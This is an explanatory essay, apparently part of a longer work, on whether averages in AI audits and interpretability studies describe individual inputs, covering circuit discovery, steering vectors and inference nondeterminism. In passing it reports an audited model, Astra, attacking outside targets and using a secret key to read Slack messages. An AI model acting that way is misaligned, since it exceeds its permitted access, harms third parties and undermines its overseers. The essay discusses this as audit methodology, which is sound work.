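On another view, the model is the person and each input is one occasion of observing it. Every audit of a single model is then already idiographic. In the 2023 essay *Is Deep Learning Research Becoming More Idiographic?*, Goree argues that the field has been moving this way. Machine-learning researchers used to prove general results about algorithms, but many academics now study the properties of particular large models, such as ChatGPT, which they cannot rebuild or inspect. Goree thinks they need what scholars in the digital humanities call a digital edition: a stable version of the model, with its training data, weights and the activations of every forward pass open to inspection.

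This view suits claims about a model's overall rate of misbehaviour, since a company releases or withdraws the model as a whole. In Phan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's 3.0% figure is a regularity within one case, like the effect of time pressure on Maria's well-being. Because there is no group, Molenaar's objection to drawing conclusions about an individual from a group doesn't apply.

But an auditor chooses the test inputs, whereas the days in Maria's diary come in the proportions in which she lives them. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra's rate of attacks on outside targets was 12% under one set of instructions and 0.4% under another. An auditor could get any overall rate in between by changing the mix of the two, so the model has no natural average until a use is specified.

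Maria's days also affect one another, since a bad night can spoil the next afternoon. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one input to the next unless its operator supplies a memory, which then becomes part of the next input. Auditors can therefore run their tests in any order, or all at once.

Calling the audit idiographic doesn't help a user who wants to know about one conversation, because the model's average over inputs may not describe any single input, just as Maria's average well-being over three months may not describe any of her days. Molenaar's question also applies within a single model, with inputs in place of people.

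### Inputs as individuals

No published work seems to state the whole non-ergodicity argument with inputs as the individuals, so one has to assemble it from Molenaar's conditions and from language-model studies done for other purposes. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, where they object that averaging over prompts assumes one stable mechanism per task. Trott mentions in a footnote that prompts could be a further source of variation among model instances.

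| Audit claim | The individual | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Models of this family develop a certain mechanism | A model | That the models are alike in this respect |
| This model misbehaves on 3% of a certain kind of task | The model, with inputs as occasions | That the test inputs represent that kind of task |
| The model is deceiving the user in this conversation | An input | That this input resembles the test inputs in the relevant respect, or direct evidence about this input |
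| The model never leaves its authorised scope | An input | That the claim holds for every input it covers |

Not all of Molenaar's argument transfers to neural networks. Birkhoff's theorem is about processes that unfold in time, but a forward pass with fixed weights is a function that takes an input and returns a list of scores. There is nothing to average over time, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

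Sampled outputs do form a series, but a very simple one. If the auditor resets the model before each run, every output to input *x* is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Such a series is stationary by construction. Its long-run rate of misbehaviour is m(x), and the average over all inputs is M. The ergodic condition for the mean then reduces to

m(x) = M for every input *x*

This is homogeneity, and an auditor can test it. Suppose that the auditor runs each input *k* times and counts the failures. The variance of these counts across inputs has two parts, much as the covariance did in the drinking example:

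variance of the counts = k × average of m(x)[1 − m(x)] + k² × variance of m(x)

The first part comes from the random draws within each input, and the second from differences between inputs. In the audit with a 2% failure rate, with *k* = 50 runs per input, the variance is 0.98 if every input carries a 2% risk and 49 if one input in fifty always fails and the rest never do. With one run per input, the variance is 0.0196 in both cases, so single runs cannot distinguish them.

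Researchers already repeat questions in this way. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) finds that small models often give different answers to the same question. It uses multiple-choice benchmarks, so checking whether an answer has changed only requires comparing letters.

Paraphrases can also serve as occasions, although each is strictly a new input. An auditor who uses them treats the request, rather than its exact wording, as the individual. Changing "about" to "involving" made little difference to the diversity of any one model's metaphors, but other changes of wording may matter a great deal, as the differences between the institute's two sets of instructions did.

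Inputs can be heterogeneous even though the model processes them all with the same weights, because one formula can behave differently in different places. The function y = |x| rises by one for each unit increase in *x* when *x* is positive and falls by one when *x* is negative. A straight line fitted to points spread evenly around zero has a slope of zero, which is wrong for every nonzero *x*. Homogeneity concerns the quantities in the auditor's description, such as a failure rate or the effect of an instruction. The weights do describe the model's behaviour on all inputs, but nobody can read a safety claim directly from billions of numbers.

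### Stationarity along a text

Token positions come in a fixed order, so it is meaningful to ask whether a model's activations are stationary across them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of two language models on passages from a large collection of texts and compared them with an artificial stationary signal.

They first estimated how many independent directions it takes to describe the activations at each position across many passages. The number rose steadily from the beginning of a passage but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. They then measured how strongly the activations at one position correlated with those at earlier positions. This correlation depended on where in the passage the two positions were as well as on the distance between them, which violates stationarity.

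The researchers also found that up to 100 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance in the activations at a position. This shows that the activations depend strongly on context, but not that they are non-stationary, since a stationary process can also have a long memory. The evidence for drift is the rising number of directions and the changing correlations.

The drift matters for sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that breaks activations into a short list of features. Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective treats the features at each position as independent draws from the same distribution. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new, and makes this assumption only about the new part. This is a form of conditioning, like subtracting Ann's averages before comparing her evenings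 with Ben's. The new part may also be correlated over time, which they leave to future work.

The meaning of an internal signal can change within a single conversation too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 model that separates factual from non-factual answers. They used general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. In some versions, a user had told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not just track what the model was about to say.

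They then replayed conversations from other sources, including one about whether the model was conscious, and tested the direction at successive points. It still separated factual from non-factual answers to general questions. For questions about the conversation's topic, the separation reversed, so that answers the researchers counted as factual scored as non-factual. The model's accuracy also fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a scripted argument about consciousness between two copies of a model, the separation flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

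Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and chose several because they involved role-play or attempts to get round a model's training. The changes were much weaker after science-fiction stories, and the smallest version of Gemma they tested showed little change. Even so, an average of the factuality scores over the whole consciousness conversation would describe neither its beginning nor its end. An auditor who studies a single conversation therefore still needs to check for stationarity.

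### Text as a mixture of sources

Activations can drift even when the text is stationary. A reader who starts in the middle of a long, uniform document also becomes better informed with each word. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the text comes from a stationary process, a well-trained model's average uncertainty about the next token never rises as the context grows.

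The text that language models learn from is non-ergodic in a strict sense, however, because it comes from many sources, and a document usually keeps the same source from beginning to end. Let Q(c) be the probability of choosing source *c*, and Q(text | c) the probability that this source produces a given text. The whole collection then follows the distribution

Q(text) = Σ Q(c) × Q(text | c), summed over all sources *c*

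*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), by Ray, Riechers and Shai of the research group Simplex, gives a simple example. Someone secretly picks one of two biased coins, with equal probability, and flips only that coin. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. The process is stationary, and across many sequences about half of the flips at each position are heads. But any one long sequence contains about 80% or about 20% heads, so the 50% average describes none of them.

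To predict the next flip, an observer has to work out which coin is in use. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the probability that it is coin A is

P(A) = 0.8ʰ × 0.2ᵗ / (0.8ʰ × 0.2ᵗ + 0.2ʰ × 0.8ᵗ)

Before any flips, P(A) is one half, and the best forecast for heads is 50%, the group average. After three heads and one tail, P(A) is 16/17, or 94%, and the forecast is 76%. With more flips, the forecast approaches the coin's own frequency of heads. The observer combines evidence about the individual with knowledge of the group, as in partial pooling.

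Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to do this. Riechers and colleagues trained some on toy texts, each about either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka. The networks' predictions were uncertain at the first "Mr.", but once the name had appeared, they predicted it with high confidence. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on flips from many coins with different biases, then tested the networks on a fair coin. The predictions got worse at first, because the early flips made the coin look biased, then improved.

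Ray and colleagues looked for the same inference inside a network. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two artificial sources. Both sources used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed the source. Each source also had three hidden states that affected what came next. An ideal observer would therefore track six probabilities, one for each hidden state of each source. A linear formula recovered these probabilities almost perfectly from the trained network's activations, with an R² of about 0.985 on contexts not used to fit it, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. As the evidence for one source grew, the part of the activations corresponding to the other shrank towards zero.

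These experiments give auditors a reason to expect that a model's behaviour depends on what kind of text an input resembles, and that an average over all inputs mixes several kinds. But the toy network appears to apply one rule of inference to every sequence, and only its estimate of the source differs. A general law can therefore hold for every input if it takes the context into account. The results are also not direct evidence about misbehaviour, since two sources may differ in style and topic but lead to the same rate of harmful outputs. Real text also has far more sources than these experiments used, and those sources overlap.

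*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) uses "non-ergodic" more loosely, applying it to models because early words in a text change the probabilities of later ones. But dependence on the past is not enough to make a process non-ergodic. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, but a long enough record might still show every kind of weather in its usual proportions.

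*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that endless generation is ergodic if the model drops the oldest token whenever its context window is full. The text eventually reaches the same long-run distribution whatever the prompt was. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, this took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not happened after a million. Ordinary models, however, can end their text, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that this makes the process non-ergodic, because nothing follows the end. An auditor can't use any of these results to determine whether two inputs carry the same risk.

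### Running the same input again

The largest difference between networks and people is that an auditor can reset a network and run it again on the same input with one thing changed. Nobody can observe the same evening of Ann's life with and without an extra drink, so psychologists compare different evenings or different people. For a network, the individual effect of a change on input *x* is simply

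m(x) with the change − m(x) without it

The auditor can estimate both terms by running the model many times. An auditor who adds a safety instruction can therefore test every input with and without it and see which ones get worse responses, whereas a clinical trial leaves open whether a treatment that helps on average also harms some patients.

In practice, repetition is less exact than this suggests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same input may give different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The output can depend on whether the model processes the input alone or in a batch with other users' requests, because the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding can make the sum depend on that order. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1000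 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But if the computer adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A tiny difference in a sum may decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. In models that reason at length, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

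Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post, points out that a graphics processor gives the same result whenever it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. The company rewrote the main operations so that batch size no longer affects the results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of an open model with this software produced identical outputs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which also lets users fix the random seed of each request, so an auditor can replay even randomly drawn outputs exactly.

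These tools are most useful to people who control the model. An outside auditor who tests it over the internet usually can't choose the batch or be sure that the version hasn't changed. If the version stays the same, the auditor can still estimate m(x) from repeated runs.

A controlled change can also alter more than the auditor intends. Adding an instruction creates a new input, which may differ from the old one in length and tone as well as content. Changing an activation directly leaves the text unchanged but may put the network in a state that no text would produce. When a model uses tools, the auditor also has to reset its environment. To repeat the task in which Astra used a secret key to read Slack messages, OpenAI would need to restore the running service, the key and the messages to their earlier state.

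## Whether one circuit explains every input of a task

To find the mechanism behind a behaviour, researchers rerun an input with one internal connection altered at a time and measure the effect of each change. They usually then average these effects over a dataset and report one circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out the whole task.

### From one patched connection to a circuit

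A standard test case is indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers describe the network as a graph. The nodes are the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and the attention heads. An edge connects one component to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has about 32,000 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has around a million.

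Activation patching measures what one edge contributes to one answer, and it takes three runs. The first run uses the original sentence, and the researcher saves every activation. The second uses a corrupted sentence that lacks the crucial information, such as "When Mary and John went out, Alice gave a drink to", where no name is repeated. The third uses the original sentence again, except that one edge carries its activation from the corrupted run. The usual measure, *m*, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If *m* is 3.0 in the first run and 2.2 in the third, the edge has a score of 0.8 on this input:

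s(e; xᵢ) = m(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ with edge e patched)

Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge on each input. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which show how much *m* would change if an activation changed slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the original and corrupted activations. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences.

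Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the steps that usually follow. The researcher averages each edge's scores over the dataset:

S(e) = [s(e; x₁) + s(e; x₂) + … + s(e; xₙ)] / n

The researcher then ranks the edges by this average and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that is faithful enough, generally at least 80%, on inputs held back for testing. Faithfulness is the ratio

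f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(G) is the average measure for the full model, m(C) is the average when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations, and m(∅) is the average when all edges do. If these are 3.0, 2.6 and −1.0, the faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9. The ratio exceeds 1 if the circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, and it is negative if m(C) is lower than m(∅).

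### What the average assumes

Suppose three edges each have an average score of 1.0. The first scores 1.0 on every input. The second scores 2.0 on half of the inputs and zero on the others, and the third does the reverse. The ranking treats them as equal, so the circuit will contain all three, although each input depends on only two of them. A fourth edge might score +2.0 on half of the inputs and −2.0 on the other half. Its average is zero, so the ranking excludes it even though it affects every answer.

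The average scores describe how the model processes each input only if the scores are similar across inputs. This is Molenaar's homogeneity condition, applied to inputs instead of people. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual workflow never checks this condition and returns one circuit whether or not it holds.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary across inputs. They treat the average over a dataset as an estimate of the mean over the whole population of inputs, with a sampling error that researchers seldom report. For two simple tasks in GPT-2 small, they computed the exact score of every edge on every input. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half the mean, and with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean.

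The exact scores contain no approximation error, so their spread reflects real differences between inputs and between the corrupted versions paired with them. But scores can differ between inputs even when the mechanism is the same. If the model is twice as confident about one sentence as about another, every edge might score twice as high on the first, with the edges ranked in the same order for both.

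Méloux and colleagues also tested how much the final circuit depends on the sample. They resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each new dataset. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

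The type of average also affected which circuit was found. In a small Llama model, on a task about comparing years, a circuit based on summed scores had an overlap of 0.57 with a typical circuit for the task, while one based on median scores had an overlap of 0.09. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs. A sum and a median can rank edges differently when a few inputs have extreme scores, which would happen if some edges mattered a great deal on a minority of inputs.

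How similar the circuits for different inputs look also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, made up of the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They then measured the share of each input's circuit that consisted of parts found in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block.

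The 88.6% is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks, because different tasks share many of the same heads and blocks. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The 3.9% doesn't prove that every input has its own mechanism, since many neurons may be interchangeable. When Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with a second scoring method, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

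### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues directly tested the effect of averaging over inputs that a model handles with different mechanisms. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one box. They found a circuit for each of these two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, and a third from a dataset with equal numbers of examples from both. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

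| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits hardly work on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% are in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly two mechanisms side by side, but a researcher who saw only its faithfulness would have no reason to suspect this.

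Addition and boxes are clearly different tasks, but a single task may also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule for the right answer. They then took 136 pairs of variants across three models and tested each variant's circuit on the other's inputs. They counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

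| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the 7 pairs in the last column are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, the harder variant may use everything the easier one uses, plus something more. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own inputs and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The totals are weak evidence about tasks in general, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every pair transferred in both directions.

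### Grouping inputs before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the inputs into groups, then finding a circuit for each group with the usual methods. This is a form of conditioning, like Adolf and Fried's remedy for differences between people. The researcher still averages, but only over inputs that seem alike.

To form the groups, the researchers take each input's list of edge scores and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. This turns the list into a pattern of ones and zeros. The patterns have up to a million entries, so the researchers compress each one to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A clustering algorithm then groups inputs with similar numbers.

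In GPT-2, this split a mixture of indirect object identification and sequence completion inputs into seven groups, each with inputs from only one task. The circuits from these groups worked on their own task but hardly at all on the other. When the researchers divided the inputs at random as a control, the resulting circuits worked about equally well on both tasks.

Within a single task the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, at least 87% of inputs landed in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But only four of the seven pairs then produced circuits that clearly separated the variants, and random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clustering was not consistently better than chance. The researchers had also set the number of groups in advance,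 which an auditor usually wouldn't know. So the method can detect large differences in mechanism but often misses smaller ones, and Rai and colleagues treat its groups as hypotheses to test.

### A circuit for each prompt

Another option is to avoid averaging and look for the circuit behind a single query, as Wu and Barez (2025) do in *Query Circuits*. One of their comparison methods averages each edge's score over the query and nine paraphrases, which treats the request as the individual. For indirect object identification, however, the "paraphrases" are nine other prompts picked at random from the dataset, so the method again assumes that these prompts are alike.

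Franco and colleagues, who object to that assumption, trace a circuit from a single forward pass, without a corrupted sentence. They start with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. When an attention head attends to a token, they divide what the head reads into many small contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction. They remove the most influential contributions one by one until the head stops attending to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. They then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

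Researchers traced circuits for many indirect object identification prompts and grouped them by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came before or after the giver's. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they fell into more clusters, which depended on the wording of the sentence.

One attention head in GPT-2 copies the recipient's name to the output in both clusters, but it responds to different signals in each. When the recipient is named second, the head responds to a signal that Franco and colleagues' software labels as marking the second item in a pair. When the recipient is named first, this signal can't identify the right name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A researcher who only listed the heads involved would find this head in both clusters and might conclude that the mechanism was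 the same.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B passed the researchers' test for having a meaningful description. Franco and colleagues established the clusters by comparing the circuits' structure and did not test whether a circuit from one cluster would work on prompts from the other.

### Different circuits that compute the same thing

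*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that circuits can differ in structure without differing in mechanism. In its copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The researchers kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control that drew on all four. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and took three fresh samples for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

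They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The circuits differed with word frequency. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and the other four models had one too. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. A researcher might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

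Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that differed between conditions by adding those found only in one condition's circuits to the edges that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition that supplied the extra edges and by 73.3 points on the others, so the edges that seemed specific to one kind of word helped almost equally with every kind. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

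Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all four models above 70 million parameters. When the researchers replaced the internal state of one of these models at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

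They attribute this to redundancy. If two routes through the network can each do the job, ACDC can remove either, and a small difference in the inputs may determine which it keeps. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band shared few edges, although each worked equally well on the other's test prompts.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected one that existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or use a table memorised in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying and disabling MLP blocks impaired only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the rules used different parts. The researchers then applied their usual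 procedure to these six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly to each other's test prompts, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control shows that the procedure can detect a clean separation in a small network built to have one, but the procedure might still miss partial differences in an ordinary model. Makou and colleagues also kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt at once, so their circuits can't show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found that the circuits differed but transferred well. In one of the five models, circuits had a small advantage of 1.9 percentage points on their own band.

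The result is compatible with Rai and colleagues', because the two groups changed different things. There is little reason to expect a copying mechanism to depend on how common a word is, but naming the eighth object in a list may well require more than naming the first. Both groups also found that a circuit's structure is a poor guide to its function. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so comparing edges could not have distinguished the two kinds. The median was lower, 0.45, for pairs that failed in both directions.

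Pooling circuits from different models can also mislead. Across all of Makou and colleagues' circuits, the share of edges common to every band correlated at 0.96 with circuit size. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01. The pattern is the same as in the drinking example, with models in place of people.

### Many circuits for the same inputs

Different circuits can perform the same task on the same inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits produced the right name on every test prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

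Chen and colleagues then looked for an indispensable core and found three edges that, on their own, gave the right answer on 86.7% of prompts. Removing these edges from the circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. They also searched for new circuits without the three edges, and none exceeded 80% accuracy.

But the core was indispensable only because they had pooled sentences that named the recipient first with sentences that named the recipient second. When they searched each kind separately, they found small, accurate circuits that didn't use any of the three edges. Without the core, they found no circuit that worked well for both kinds. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuits also divide by the order of the names.

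Accuracy is a lenient test, however, because a circuit passes if it gives the right name the higher score, even if it gets there in a way the full model does not. Chen and colleagues argue that all of their circuits are active in the normal model. Their experiments clearly show that each circuit can do the task on its own, but they are weaker evidence of how much the full model relies on each circuit for a given prompt.

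### Circuits and the model's mistakes

A stricter test is whether a circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts for indirect object identification, and it got the name wrong on 884 of them. They tested four circuits, one that other researchers had worked out by hand and three found by automated methods. When they replaced all activations outside each circuit with averages, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

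The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors. On the rest, it gave the right answer. Because errors are so rare on this task, the circuit still agreed with the model on almost 99% of all prompts. This matters for audits because auditors usually want to explain the rare failures.

One possible reason circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers is that the model was nearly undecided on the prompts it got wrong, so any small disturbance could change its choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap shrank in several multiple-choice tests but remained for every circuit on indirect object identification. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. On one set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors,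 and a small circuit still matched 80.3% of correct answers but 54.4% of errors. On another task, completing the documentation of a computer program, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found some of the parts missing from the handmade circuit. They restored attention-head outputs at 63 selected combinations of head and position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

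Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. For 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with the corresponding information for "snack". This change alone restored the right name in 107 cases. The circuit for the task as a whole had therefore left out an identifiable cause of these errors.

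### How to tell a real difference from an artefact

Two circuits with different edges may reflect two mechanisms, two equally good routes or noise in the method used to find them. A transfer test can help separate these possibilities. The researcher divides the inputs into groups, finds a circuit for each, and measures how well each circuit works on every group's held-out inputs. If another group's circuit works as well as the group's own, the difference in edges is not evidence that the mechanisms differ. If transfer between two groups fails in both directions, but circuits from repeated samples of the same group do transfer, the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two groups.

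The test has to keep only the edges that the method selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which lets information through by other routes. In Makou and colleagues' models, this practice raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make a circuit that transfers poorly appear to transfer well.

A successful transfer can still mislead if a group mixes inputs that the model handles by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit works on both addition and entity binding because it contains a mechanism for each. Researchers therefore have to divide the inputs correctly before looking for circuits, and they can't get that division from the transfer test. Known differences in format, a clustering of edge scores or traces of single prompts can suggest one.

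Suppose an auditor finds a circuit for refusing harmful requests and wants to know whether it also operates when users write in another language. The auditor should find a second circuit from requests in that language and test each circuit on the other's inputs. To check a single conversation, the auditor can disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the model's response stays the same. If the full model complied with a harmful request but the circuit alone would have refused it, the circuit does not explain that response, even if it is faithful on average.

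## Average effects that hide opposite effects on single inputs

Auditors also average results over inputs when they test an intervention, such as a new safety instruction or an edit to the model's activations. They could report the effect on every input, because they can run the model on the same input with and without the intervention, but most studies report only the mean.

### Individual, average and absolute effects

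The individual effect Δᵢ is the outcome on input *i* with the change minus the outcome without it. The outcome can be a probability of misbehaviour, an accuracy or a score. The average effect and the mean absolute effect over *n* inputs are

average effect = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

mean absolute effect = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

Suppose an intervention raises a model's honesty score by 3 points on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1.0, and the mean absolute effect is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. An auditor who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the intervention slightly raises the score on every input.

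The average effect is the gains minus the losses, and the mean absolute effect is the gains plus the losses, so an auditor with both figures can work out that the losses come to (2.6 − 1.0)/2 = 0.8 points per input. The auditor still can't tell how the losses are distributed, since 8% of inputs losing 10 points each would give the same 0.8. They would also need the share of inputs with losses, or the average loss among the worst-affected inputs.

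### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, for example towards honesty or refusal. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. The model reads a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour. The researchers run the question once with the letter of that answer added at the end and once with the other letter, and record one layer's activations at the letter each time. Subtracting the second set from the first gives a difference dᵢ for that question. The steering vector is the average of these differences:

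v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

They steer the model on a new question by adding λv to the same layer's activations at the last token, where λ sets the strength. They then measure the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Tan and colleagues did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is the change in the score difference per unit of λ. They call a question "anti-steerable" if its slope is negative, which means that steering pushes the model away from the behaviour.

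### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how steerability varies from one example to another. They tested 40 datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes, on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For every behaviour, some questions were anti-steerable, meaning that they had a negative slope and steering towards the behaviour pushed the model away from it. The hardest datasets to steer often contained two clusters of questions, and in many of these datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

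Random sampling can't explain these results, because the researchers read the model's scores directly instead of sampling answers. But a negative slope may be very small. If steering hardly affected a behaviour, about half of the slopes might fall just below zero, which would be a failure to steer rather than a harmful effect. The separate clusters suggest that some datasets contain real opposite effects. A change in the scores may also be too small to change the model's answer.

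The answer format caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, so that the vector would not simply point from "A" to "B". But steering still worked better towards B on one dataset about accepting correction, and towards A on one about self-awareness. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the model was usually easier to steer towards "Yes". Balancing the training questions removes the letter from the average difference, but it doesn't make the vector work equally well for both letters. These format effects explained much of the variance on some datasets and little on others. An auditor would have to discover that they matter before conditioning on them.

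Changing the training prompts did not make steering vectors reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced a positive effect on average but often the opposite effect on single samples, and none was clearly best. The position at which researchers read the activations may matter more. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, when a model had to complete a stated relation, vectors taken just before the answer steered reliably, while vectors taken after it were much weaker. Tan and colleagues took theirs at the answer letter, so some of the unreliability they found may come from where they read the activations.

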